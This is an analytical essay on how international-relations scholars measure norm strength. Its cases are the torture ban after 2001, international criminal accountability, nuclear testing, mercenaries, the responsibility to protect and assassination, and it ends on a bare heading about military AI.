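Laws, treaties, speeches, conduct, excuses and surveys each capture part of a norm, so some researchers score the same norm on several indicators. They disagree about which indicators to use, especially whether to include conduct. Two studies illustrate the method. One examines the ban on torture after the United States broke it, and the other examines the norm that individuals should stand trial for atrocities.

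### Four sets of indicators

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) set out an early scheme with three indicators: specificity (how clearly the rules define what is forbidden), durability (how long they have lasted and how well they have survived violations) and concordance (how widely governments accept them in diplomacy and treaties). Legro applied the scheme to norms against sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using poison gas. In the Second World War, governments broke the first two norms and largely kept to the third. The strength of the norms did not explain this pattern well, and Legro attributed it mainly to the organisational cultures of the armed forces.

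Michal Ben-Josef Hirsch and Jennifer Dixon use only two indicators in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*. These are international concordance and international institutionalisation, which is how far international rules and bodies embody the norm. They deliberately exclude states' conduct. According to Stimmer, they measure concordance by how international organisations and advocacy groups refer to a norm in their reports and respond to violations. Stimmer objects that states' reactions matter at least as much.

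Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon applied their scheme to two norms for countries emerging from war or dictatorship. They found that legal accountability, which requires trials for past abuses, became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong. Truth-seeking, which requires an official inquiry into what happened, emerged later and remains weak. Dozens of countries have set up truth commissions, so a researcher who judged strength by practice might have rated truth-seeking higher.

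Deitelhoff and Zimmermann have the broadest list of indicators: concordance, third-party reactions, compliance and implementation. The first two mainly show whether others accept the norm, and the last two whether it guides what governments do.

Simmons and Jo pay more attention to who supports a norm. They consider a norm robust if its supporters come from different regions and include international organisations, the public, advocacy groups and rebels, and if institutions at several levels back it. Some groups' support, they add, may matter more than others', depending on the norm's subject. Government support might matter most when the norm concerns declaring war, but less when it concerns crimes whose perpetrators and victims are individuals.

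| Scheme | What researchers count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Legro | Clarity of the rules, how well they have lasted, acceptance by governments | The conduct that the norm is meant to explain |
| Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | References and responses by international bodies, international rules and institutions | States' conduct, most national law |
| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Acceptance, reactions to violations, conduct, national and international implementation | How varied the supporters are |
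| Simmons and Jo | Range of supporters and institutions | A fixed scale or set of weights |

Three of the four schemes include some version of concordance, but its meaning varies. A norm that diplomats praise and advocacy groups ignore would score high on Legro's version and low on Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's, so two studies that report "high concordance" may have measured different things.

### Whether conduct belongs in the score

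A norm hardly seems strong if nobody follows it, which is a reason to include conduct among the indicators. Simmons and Jo cite research that treats election monitoring as a norm because so many states practise it, and other research that considers a norm to be degenerating once violations become the rule. The argument against including conduct is the circularity that Finnemore and Sikkink point out. If Legro had included wartime behaviour, the ban on gas would have ranked first by definition.

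This rules out conduct as an indicator only when a researcher wants to know whether a norm restrains governments. A researcher who wants to know how a challenge affected a norm can include conduct, because she is trying to explain the change in the norm. But she should exclude the challenger's own conduct, or she will count the violation as one of its own effects.

Conduct is also harder to separate from the other indicators than it appears from the lists. If a norm requires states to prosecute war criminals, a trial is both implementation and compliance. The responsibility to protect requires states to act against atrocities abroad, so sanctions are both a third-party reaction and compliance. Dropping the compliance score would therefore still leave conduct in the measure of either norm.

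Stimmer objects that researchers have to decide what counts as a violation, or as the core of a norm, before they can score anything. The states concerned may disagree with those decisions. Stimmer would instead look at how a dispute changes a norm's precision and scope. Precision is how clear states' shared expectations are. Scope consists of how many situations the norm covers (breadth) and how many important actors accept it (depth).

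A norm can lose breadth while gaining depth. The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of terrorism suspects, and courts objected that people on it had no fair way to challenge their listing. The Council then had an independent ombudsperson review requests for removal. This reduced the Council's freedom to decide, but courts and listed people became more willing to accept its authority. Stimmer's approach suits a single dispute like this one, and Stimmer accepts that a broader set of indicators may make sense for tracing a norm from its emergence to the present.

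### The torture ban after 2001

*Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019) uses Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's four indicators to examine whether American torture of terrorism suspects weakened the norm against torture internationally. For each indicator, the article sets out what to expect if the norm had weakened, which makes it harder to interpret every result as a sign that the norm held.

The CIA ran its secret detention and interrogation programme from late 2001 to early 2009 and held at least 119 prisoners. Government lawyers argued in 2002 and 2003 that the president could authorise torture. Because the ban on torture allows no exceptions, Schmidt and Sikkink regard this argument as a disguised challenge to the ban's validity, although officials kept saying in public that the United States did not torture.

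**Concordance.** More than 120 countries had ratified the UN Convention against Torture by 2000, and 162 had by 2017. Lesch and colleagues put the number at 173 in 2023. No state withdrew from the convention or from the European and Inter-American treaties against torture. Ratification slowed, but fewer countries were left to join.

The opt-outs are less reassuring. Only seven of the countries that had ratified by 2000, about 6%, had made reservations that could seriously undermine the treaty. Ten of the later group, nearly a quarter, used a clause that lets a state reject the monitoring committee's power to investigate it. Four refused to accept the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done in 1994. American policy may have encouraged them, but late joiners also tend to be reluctant, so the share might have risen anyway.

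Other states became more willing to challenge such reservations. Few had objected before 2000, but afterwards 26 countries, most of them European, formally objected to reservations by states including Pakistan, Vietnam, Qatar and the United States. Qatar then withdrew its reservations, perhaps in response. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that concordance did not decline worldwide, although part of the increase in objections may reflect the larger number of reservations.

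**Third-party reactions.** Schmidt and Sikkink searched 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. The cables show what foreign officials told American diplomats in private. Dutch officials raised the legal status of detainees at Guantánamo Bay at every bilateral discussion of human rights between August 2002 and August 2003. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union did not criticise the secret prisons in a public statement until December 2006, three months after President Bush had acknowledged them.

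Some allies also acted on their objections, which hurt their relations with Washington. The Netherlands delayed its deployment of troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years because of worries about what would happen to prisoners. Finland delayed ratifying an extradition treaty until 2007, and Britain began requiring the American embassy to request permission for intelligence flights through British airports.

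Other governments borrowed American arguments. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had adopted the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify its own actions. After an alleged coup attempt in the Gambia, the authorities tortured some detainees, and the speaker of parliament defended extraordinary measures by comparing them with Guantánamo. Yet China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba used the scandal to argue that the United States had no standing to criticise others, which presupposes that torture is wrong. Schmidt and Sikkink found no state that praised torture or said the ban no longer held.

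The cables are more candid than speeches, but they have gaps. They include no top-secret cables, and they cover some countries mostly after 2006. The foreign officials were also still speaking to an audience. For example, a Dutch diplomat may have complained to an American one in order to report the complaint to parliament.

**Compliance.** If American conduct had made torture more acceptable, torture should have increased elsewhere after 2002. In the CIRI data, the average torture score got worse mainly between 1981 and 1990 and was roughly flat after 2000. Monitors may have become stricter, but Schmidt and Sikkink point out that this cannot explain a flat score, since stricter monitoring should have made conduct look worse.

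After 2001, torture scores worsened relative to other states in those that took an active part in the CIA programme, but the world average barely shows this. A 2013 report by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, identified 40 such states, which helped to kidnap suspects, hosted a secret prison or tortured prisoners on behalf of the United States. Before 2001, their scores did not differ significantly from those of other states. They made up only a fifth of all states, so if their average worsened by 0.2 points on the three-step scale, the world average would worsen by only 0.04.

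Schmidt and Sikkink checked which countries' scores had changed, to test whether monitors had merely started to watch the participants more closely. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, published an inquiry into European involvement in 2007, so closer scrutiny should have affected European scores most. But Romania was the only European country among those behind a jump in 2006 and 2007. The others included Algeria, Jordan, Malaysia and Yemen. Publicity from the European inquiry is therefore an unlikely explanation, though closer monitoring of the Middle East remains possible.

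Schmidt and Sikkink think that working with the CIA gave these governments a green light. But governments facing armed groups may have had reasons both to help the CIA and to torture more of their own prisoners. One of the article's examples fits either explanation. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia used secret detention and torture after their collaboration, but in response to the fighting in Somalia and rebellions in Ethiopia. The jump also came from only nine countries. If each moved by one step, that would have shifted the participants' average by 0.23. The divergence therefore suggests a causal effect, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison of 40 states with the rest of the world first implies.

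**Implementation.** Schmidt and Sikkink looked for signs that governments were dismantling anti-torture institutions and found that governments were creating more of them. By 2011, 61 states had ratified an additional protocol on inspecting places of detention, and 38 had designated national inspection bodies. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 2 in 1999 to 32 in 2001, 94 in 2011 and 117 in 2017.

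Schmidt and Sikkink say that the rate of new invitations would have fallen if American policy had undermined implementation, and that it did not fall. Their figures show a fall from 15 a year between 1999 and 2001 to about 6 a year over the next decade. This need not mean that the norm was weakening, because new schemes often attract their keenest supporters first. But with only two years of data from before the American challenge, we cannot tell from the invitations whether the challenge had an effect.

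The court cases are stronger evidence. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia and two Italians over the kidnapping of a terrorism suspect in Milan. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport, which it ruled amounted to torture. The court later ruled against Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania. But in the United States, Congress gave officials retroactive immunity, and the Obama administration ended the programme without holding anyone accountable.

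Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the American challenge affected compliance and some reactions, especially among undemocratic states that had helped the CIA, but not concordance or implementation worldwide. They attribute much of the resistance from allies to fear of prosecution. An Irish official warned in 2004 that if prisoner flights were landing at Shannon airport, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland itself was violating the torture conventions. The reactions are therefore better evidence that the law had force than that officials took the norm for granted.

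### International criminal law and the range of supporters

Simmons and Jo study the norm that individuals should answer for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They found that the number of UN General Assembly resolutions mentioning war crimes and crimes against humanity rose over the two decades from 1993. The United States and China abstained when the Security Council referred Sudan's Darfur region to the International Criminal Court in 2005, but both voted to refer Libya in 2011.

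Support was much narrower in 2014, when Russia and China vetoed a resolution to refer Syria to the Court. Fifty-eight states had sponsored it, fewer than half of the Court's members. By Simmons and Jo's count, nearly 70% of the sponsors were European, five were from Latin America and two were from Asia. European states had made up 46% of the "like-minded" group that pushed for the Court's creation in the 1990s.

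Simmons and Jo do not turn diversity into a number, but a standard formula can do so:

effective number of regions = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here each s is one region's share of the supporters. Six regions with equal shares would give a result of 6. The Syria sponsors also came from six regions, but their result is only about 2.0, the same as for a coalition split evenly between two regions. The result depends on how researchers divide the world into regions, so they need to fix the regions in advance.

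Opinion polls suggest broad but shallow support. In a 2005 Gallup survey of 67 countries, about 45% of respondents viewed the Court favourably and 13% unfavourably, although many people in such surveys know little about it. Opinion in Kenya is more informative, because the Court was prosecuting the country's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his government campaigned against it. Still, 61% of Kenyans called the Court's involvement important in fighting impunity, and 55% opposed leaving it. But some respondents were probably judging Kenyatta more than the norm. Among the Luo, who mostly supported the opposition, 87% backed the Court, compared with 34% to 44% in the two ethnic groups that mostly supported the government.

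Simmons and Jo also examined rebel groups, which might be expected to resist rules that limit how they fight. They compared an archive of rebel commitments with a list of civil wars and found that about 60 of some 300 groups active between 1980 and 2015 had committed to humanitarian standards. Over time, humanitarian language became more common in the documents and political demands became less common. The commitments show that the norm reaches beyond governments, but four-fifths of the groups made none. Many of the documents concern land mines or child soldiers and contain little about criminal trials. Groups seeking recognition also have a reason to sign.

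Court records show that the norm has led to convictions. The special court for Sierra Leone convicted on 54% of war crimes charges, compared with about a quarter at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The International Criminal Court had convicted only two people by the end of 2015. Simmons and Jo warn against treating a high conviction rate as success, since a court can achieve one by holding unfair trials or taking only easy cases. Governments in every region had also written international crimes into national law, which is stronger evidence of the norm's standing because domestic courts can then act where international courts do not.

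Simmons and Jo conclude that the core norm is robust but that its application remains in dispute. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon similarly judge legal accountability to be a strong norm. Lesch and colleagues, who traced how African objections to the Court became more radical, are more worried. They note that the African Union called on its members in 2016 to leave the Court. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir also travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment, and few African governments criticised the failures to arrest him. But by 2024 only Burundi and the Philippines had left the Court.

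These studies differ partly because they examine different evidence. Simmons and Jo give weight to the 164 human rights groups that opposed the African Union's position, while Lesch and colleagues concentrate on governments. The studies also word the norm differently, which matters because a government may agree that war criminals should face trial and still reject a duty to hand over a sitting president to a court in The Hague.

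### Why varied support may last longer

Simmons and Jo compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. Shares in ten airlines can all lose value when fuel prices rise, so they are more likely to fall together than shares in ten unrelated industries. Likewise, if all the states that support a ban on war crimes are in the same region and face the same rebel threat, they may abandon the ban together.

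Suppose a norm has ten supporters, each with a 10% chance of abandoning it in the next decade. On average, it will lose one. If the supporters decide independently, the chance of losing at least half of them is about 0.16%. If they all face the same threat and would all leave together, the chance is 10%, about sixty times as high. The number of supporters and the average loss are the same in both cases, so neither can be used to detect this difference.

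The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty fit this argument well. Five members that feared Russia left within a few months, but most of the others faced no such threat and stayed. Simmons and Jo add that varied support makes a norm harder to dismiss as one region's special interest. It also makes enforcement more credible, because some supporters will have the means to act.

However, regional variety does not make up for the absence of critical states. When Simmons and Jo wrote, the Court's members came from several regions, but three of the five permanent members of the Security Council and six of the ten most populous countries had not joined. Regional variety also protects a norm only against pressures that affect some states and not others. It would help little if a new weapon gave every government the same reason to break the norm.

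### Sums, latent variables and profiles

After scoring a norm on several indicators, a researcher can add the scores, estimate a single underlying strength from them, or report them separately. Adding is the simplest option, but very different norms can have the same total. In this invented example, each indicator runs from 0 to 4.

| Indicator | Norm A | Norm B |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 4 | 1 |
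| Third-party reactions | 3 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1 | 4 |
| Implementation | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **10** |

Governments profess norm A and condemn violators, but many break it themselves. Nearly all governments comply with norm B and have procedures for doing so, but few call it a duty or object when another government stops complying. A campaigner would need to improve enforcement of norm A and persuade more governments that norm B is a duty, but the two summed scores don't show this difference.

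Changes in different indicators can also cancel out. If a powerful state breaks norm A and others copy it, the compliance score may fall from 1 to 0, while louder protests from the remaining supporters may raise the score for third-party reactions from 3 to 4. The total is still 10, although the norm has become more disputed. Something similar could have happened with torture after 2001, when more states objected to treaty reservations while the conduct of the CIA's partners deteriorated.

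Weighting indicators equally is also a choice. If concordance counts double, norm A scores 14 and norm B scores 11. If compliance counts double instead, the scores are reversed. CIRI's overall index of physical abuse has the same problem because it adds the scores for torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Torture worsened in the 1980s, while political imprisonment declined over the longer period that Schmidt and Sikkink plotted. Someone looking only at the total could miss both trends.

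A latent-variable model, like the one Fariss used for human rights, estimates the weights from the data, so the researcher does not have to choose them. It also estimates how uncertain the result is. But it assumes that one quantity underlies all the indicators. If concordance, reactions and implementation tend to rise together while compliance varies separately, the model will give compliance a weight near zero, and its estimate of "strength" will mostly measure acceptance. A model with two latent variables, one for acceptance and one for conduct, would avoid this.

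Such models also need far more data than most studies of norms have. Schmidt and Sikkink compared one norm before and after one challenge, which provides far too little data to estimate four weights.

The remaining option is a profile, which reports each indicator separately, as Schmidt and Sikkink did. Profiles often do not produce a ranking, however. One norm is clearly stronger than another if it scores at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. If the four scores were unrelated and there were no ties, only one pair of norms in eight could be ranked this way. Real indicators tend to be related, so more pairs could be ranked, but many comparisons would still depend on which indicator matters most. Researchers could also emphasise whichever indicator suits their argument, unless they say beforehand what result on each one would count as decline.

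A profile of separate scores is nevertheless better than a total for judging a norm's stage, because stages differ in their pattern of scores and not just in the sum. Governments in a cascade may adopt a norm quickly but neglect to enforce it, while officials who have internalised a norm should carry it out without outside pressure. Either case could produce a total of 10. Researchers who need a single number, for example to compare many norms statistically, can publish the separate scores alongside it so that others can check whether different weights would change the result.

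## How the indicators disagree and what each disagreement means

A profile that lists each indicator separately often places the same norm in two or three stages at once. Some of these conflicts recur across norms, and each has at least two plausible explanations. Researchers therefore need to know what further evidence would distinguish between the explanations.

### Nuclear testing: compliance without a treaty in force

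Governments carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. About nine in ten states have ratified it. Tonga became the 179th on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 specific states. Eight of them have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states among the parties.

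States' conduct on nuclear testing looks very different. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a federation of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, describes all signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as compliant. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. India and Pakistan each held a short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The norm against nuclear testing appears to be late in its cascade if measured by the number of ratifications, and internalised if measured by how rarely states test. But if measured by whether critical states have accepted a legal duty not to test, it is still emerging among those with nuclear weapons.

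Government statements do not fit neatly into any of these stages. In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that nobody could tell whether this meant explosions or missile tests, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle the matter. Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. Governments that took the ban for granted would not discuss abandoning it, so these threats are evidence against internalisation in Washington and Moscow.

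The long pause in testing may be due to the norm restraining governments, or to the major powers no longer gaining much from tests. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than any other country. The experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would do the same and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain American restraint without a norm. The phrase "on an equal basis" also suggests a bargain that lasts only while others keep it.

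This second explanation fits China less well, because China stopped after only 45 tests and had more to learn from further ones. But the United States alleges that China tests in secret. A government can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how American scientists imitated this with conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 to improve detection. If the allegation is true, the compliance record is wrong, but China's secrecy and denials would still suggest that it expects others to condemn testing.

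The best further evidence would be how other governments respond to a confirmed nuclear test. If they test too, the restraint was mostly a bargain. If they condemn the test and hold back despite having something to gain from testing, the norm explains more of the restraint. The 1998 tests are mixed evidence. Pakistan tested within 17 days of India, but no third country followed, the Security Council condemned both countries, and both then stopped testing. Overall, the evidence fits a late cascade that depends partly on reciprocity.

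### Mercenaries: a strong norm and a weak law

The UN convention against mercenaries has attracted far fewer ratifications than the test-ban treaty. Negotiators completed it in 1989, but it took nearly twelve years to enter into force. The United Nations' treaty record, *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries*, lists only 37 parties, less than a fifth of the UN's members. Judged by ratifications, the norm against mercenaries never got past the emergence stage.

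Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, argues that the norm against mercenaries was strong even though the law was weak. The usual explanations for the weak law are that states cared too little to write a better one, left loopholes on purpose, or settled for the minimum that everyone could accept. Another is that African states wanted the law and powerful Western states did not. Percy thinks the law is weak because of what the norm condemns, which is fighting for money outside the control of a sovereign state. Negotiators therefore made financial motive part of the legal definition, and motive is very hard to prove. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a fighter must meet six conditions to count as a mercenary. A simpler definition might have been easier to enforce, but it could also have covered foreigners who fight for a cause.

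Negotiating records can help decide between these explanations. Governments that wanted loopholes would probably have pressed for vaguer duties, while those that shared the norm would probably have argued about how to distinguish mercenaries from other foreign fighters.

States' reactions to mercenaries also support Percy, at least until the 1990s. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* recounts that the UN condemned mercenaries in Congo and Angola in the 1960s and 1970s. When companies began selling combat services in the mid-1990s, they drew immediate criticism. Companies that offered only defensive services stayed in business, while those that offered combat disappeared.

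Combat companies have since returned. Petersohn identifies eleven contracts between 2013 and 2019, in Nigeria, Syria, Ukraine, Libya, Mozambique and Yemen, and finds no widespread outcry. Conduct and reactions now suggest regression, but no government tried to change the norm. Nigeria hired about 100 foreigners who fought the armed group Boko Haram, and its president called them "technicians". South Africa's defence ministry said it knew nothing about their company operating there.

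Petersohn explains this with game theory. States that benefit from the norm most want everyone to obey it. If someone breaks it, they would rather overlook the violation unnoticed than punish it, because punishment is burdensome, but they would rather punish it than be seen overlooking it. They should therefore ignore violations that attract little attention and punish those that attract a lot. The Nigerian contract fits the first half of this prediction. A search of news reports found 17 items about it, compared with 465 about Blackwater, the American company whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in 2007. On this account, states stay silent because enforcement is burdensome, so their silence does not mean that they approve.

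On a rival reading, states have narrowed the norm. Krahmann (2012) argues in *From ‘Mercenaries’ to ‘Private Security Contractors’* that legal debates have recast those who provide armed force for profit. The 2008 Montreux Document, a statement of good practice for such companies, has attracted more states than the UN convention, and faster. But it reflects a distinction between defensive services, which states tolerate, and offensive combat, which they do not. A narrower norm can explain why states accept guards, but not why governments disguise combat contracts.

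Well-publicised cases are the most useful for choosing between these readings. The European Union sanctioned the Wagner Group, a notorious Russian company, in 2021, but it cited human rights abuses, so the sanctions are weaker evidence for a norm against mercenaries as such. In 2023 President Putin publicly said that the Russian state had financed Wagner, after officials had denied any connection for years. If other governments also openly acknowledged combat contracts, the case for regression would be much stronger.

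### The responsibility to protect: unanimous words and disputed use

The responsibility to protect (R2P) has the opposite problem, because support for its wording exceeds support for its use. A researcher who counted the UN's unopposed endorsements of 2005 and 2006 would put it in a late cascade or internalisation. Simmons and Jo warn that this consensus conceals serious disputes over application. In May 2021, 115 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on R2P, 15 voted against and 28 abstained. These votes don't measure support for the doctrine alone, because the resolution also made R2P a permanent agenda item. Indonesia voted against and said it objected to the agenda item, not the doctrine.

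The disagreement over use was clearest in 2011. In March the Security Council authorised force in Libya by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstaining. In October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, although the draft did not authorise force. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

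The Syria veto may mean that Russia and China accept R2P but dispute when others may act on it, or that they reject any duty that overrides a government's consent. In December 2013 both voted to authorise force to protect civilians in the Central African Republic, so they do not oppose every protective intervention. But that country's authorities had asked for help, while Syria's government had not. Syria was also a Russian ally, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether consent or the alliance mattered more.

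A better test would be a government that refuses outside help and has no protector on the Council. Libya in 2011 was such a case, and Russia and China let the resolution pass. A similar case today would show whether they objected to R2P itself or to how NATO had used it in Libya. Until then, a duty to use force against an unwilling government is best placed in the emergence stage, even though states speak of a government's duty towards its own people as settled.

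### Assassination: unchanged law and a decaying norm in one state

Sometimes officials in one country stop treating the norm as a limit even though the law stays the same. President Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and later presidents kept the ban. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *How Norms Die* that American officials had come to take the ban seriously. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel went on television and condemned Israel's killing of Palestinian militants as "extrajudicial killings". In a poll the next month, 68% of Americans disapproved of the Israeli policy.

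In 2002 an American drone killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen. By 2014 the United States had carried out about 390 strikes in Pakistan and more than 1,000 in Afghanistan, according to figures Kutz cites. John Brennan, who oversaw the programme, publicly defended it in 2012 as necessary, proportionate and humane. In 2014, 66% of voters supported drone strikes abroad. A researcher who looked only at the executive order would still have called the norm internalised, even though conduct and official justifications suggested regression.

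Kutz describes four changes that mark a norm's death. Officials begin to discuss options they previously excluded, and then they weigh the norm against other goals instead of treating it as absolute. Next they see it mainly as an obstacle to get around. Finally they stop mentioning it. Researchers can look for these changes in records of meetings and use them to distinguish being guided by a norm from obeying it. Compliance records are not enough for this, because they would be the same for a government that never considered an assassination and one that rejected it as too risky.

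The rival reading is that the ban never covered these killings. Long before 2001, military lawyers had distinguished political assassination from killing enemy commanders in war. "Friction, not Erosion", Großklaus's study of assassination norms, places those norms where sovereignty and liberal values conflict. The polls cannot settle which reading is right, because the 2001 poll was about Israel's policy and the 2014 poll was about America's. The difference between their results therefore does not measure a change of opinion.

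US condemnation of other countries is better evidence. The State Department had listed Israel's targeted killings among serious human rights abuses, but in its report for 2004 it moved them into a longer list of excessive force by both sides. The choice of targets also matters. In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, announced it openly and claimed self-defence. If the ban no longer rules out killing a senior official of a foreign state outside a declared war, it covers much less than it did in 1976. This suggests that the norm has narrowed considerably in the United States. It would be evidence of worldwide decline only if unrelated governments adopted the same practice or arguments.

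### Whether norms can die

Kutz's essay is part of a wider debate about how norms decay. McKeown argued in *Norm regress* (2007) that members of the Bush administration had set out to change what the torture ban meant to Americans, much as campaigners promote a new norm. The result was a crisis of legitimacy in the United States, although acceptance of the ban remained high elsewhere. McKeown thought further torture by liberal states could spread the crisis abroad.

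Charli Carpenter, writing in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), was not convinced by McKeown, who relied heavily on the American public's apathy. Carpenter thought that the right indicator for an international norm was how other states reacted. But Carpenter took seriously the idea that a state damages a norm more by openly claiming a right to break it than by breaking it and denying it. If so, activists who press a government to explain a secret policy could further damage the norm by prompting the government to defend the policy in public.

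In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn (2016) tried to predict which norms die. They argue that a challenge succeeds when the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. What happens to the norm then depends on how precise it is and whether the wider context is changing. A precise norm in a changing context dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable context survives with a narrower scope. By this reasoning, a successful challenge would be more likely to end the ban on nuclear testing than R2P. However, the theory rests on six illustrative cases, which is too few to test several conditions at once.

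Percy and Sandholtz reject most reports of norm death. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules, can survive many violations, and usually become obsolete, change or give way to another norm. One of their examples is the norm against mercenaries, which Panke and Petersohn counted among the dead or dying in 2012. Petersohn's later study of combat contracts, however, treats it as still existing.

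Part of this disagreement is about how to define a norm's death. Percy and Sandholtz say a norm has died only if it no longer exists in any form, and few norms would meet that condition. Their approach can also overstate survival, because almost any later rule on the same subject could count as a modified version of the old one. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing down beforehand what the norm forbids, then checking whether governments still expect one another to comply. By this test, a ban on hiring foreigners for any armed role has largely disappeared, but a ban on hiring them for offensive combat may survive.

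### The order in which indicators change

When campaigners promote a norm through a treaty, supportive speeches usually come first, followed by signatures, ratifications, national laws, and finally budgets and training. States that have to change their behaviour often do so only after ratifying. The delays between these steps vary greatly. Land-mine campaigners won binding commitments from a third of states within twenty months of winning declared support from a third, whereas the mercenary convention came more than a decade after the outcry over Angola. Excuses for violations can appear as early as the end of the emergence stage, and routine compliance with little debate comes last.

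Conduct can also change before a treaty exists. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium, four years before negotiators finished the test-ban treaty. In such cases, reciprocity or self-interest may have prompted the change, and researchers should check whether a sense of duty developed later.

When a norm weakens, private discussion usually changes first and the law last. American drone strikes began in 2002, the State Department softened its criticism of Israel in the report for 2004, and Brennan publicly defended the strikes in 2012. The executive order remained in place throughout. Repealing a law attracts attention, but officials can quietly ignore or reinterpret it. Krieger and Liese (2023), in *Much Attacked, Still Standing*, likewise observe that a norm can lose its influence on behaviour while the law stays formally the same. They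 add that norms survive better when courts, important states and advocacy groups are willing to accept the burden of defending them.

Researchers rarely see these changes in the order they happen. The earliest signs are in confidential memos and meetings, which may become public only years after the conduct has changed. By the time a law is abandoned, the norm may have been weak for a long time. But a government that means to obey the law leaves a treaty before breaking it, so its withdrawal can come before its conduct changes. The governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, gave notice before using any mines.

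### Combining the evidence

Some indicators are useful only for particular stages. To tell emergence from a cascade, researchers can check whether states are adopting the norm without a strong domestic movement for it. To tell a cascade from internalisation, they can look at unprompted enforcement, private deliberations and how violators respond to accusations. The first signs of regression are open claims of a right to violate the norm and weaker reactions from states that used to defend it.

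A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two stages. It is the probability of seeing the evidence in one stage divided by the probability of seeing it in the other. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Emergence | Cascade | Internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states have ratified a treaty | 5% | 60% | 75% |
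| A violator hides or excuses its act | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| A violator claims a right to act, or explains nothing | 85% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose a researcher initially considers all three stages equally likely. Wide ratification then makes a cascade twelve times as likely as emergence (60 / 5), but internalisation only 1.25 times as likely as a cascade (75 / 60), so it hardly helps to distinguish a cascade from internalisation.

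If a violator then hides or excuses its act, the odds of internalisation over a cascade rise by a factor of 2.25 (90 / 40), to about 2.8 to 1. If the violator instead claims a right to act, the odds fall to one-sixth of their starting value, making a cascade almost five times as likely as internalisation. One open claim can therefore shift the odds more than a hundred ratifications. If military secrecy is enough to explain why a government hid its act, hiding it barely changes the odds.

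Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each stage, and often they are not. Suppose a government ratifies a treaty, passes a law and praises the norm at the United Nations, and each act alone would triple the odds of a cascade. If the acts were independent, together they would raise even odds to 27 to 1. If one aid agreement required all three, they would count as a single piece of evidence and raise the odds to only 3 to 1.

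Shared sources cause the same problem. If no journalist discovers a combat contract, a researcher will record neither a violation nor any failure to protest, and the norm will look strong on both compliance and third-party reactions. Before combining two indicators, researchers should ask whether one event, one government's pressure or one missing report could explain both, and if so, count them as one piece of evidence.

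The table applies this reasoning to the four cases.

| Pattern | Likely stage | Commonest misreading | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total compliance without a treaty in force (nuclear testing) | Late cascade, partly dependent on reciprocity | Treating the absence of tests as proof of internalisation | How other nuclear-armed states respond to a confirmed test |
| Strong norm, weak law (mercenaries) | Cascade until the 1990s, possible regression since 2013 | Treating weak law as proof that states do not care | Negotiating records, and whether governments defend combat contracts once they become public |
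| Unanimous words, disputed use (responsibility to protect) | Internalisation in speech of a state's duty to its own people, emergence for force without consent | Counting endorsements of the doctrine as support for intervention | Votes on a government that refuses help and has no protector on the Security Council |
| Law intact while a norm decays in one state (assassination) | Regression in that state, with no proof of wider decline | Treating an unchanged law as an unchanged norm | Which killings the government still condemns, and whether unrelated states copy its arguments |

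## Limits on military AI

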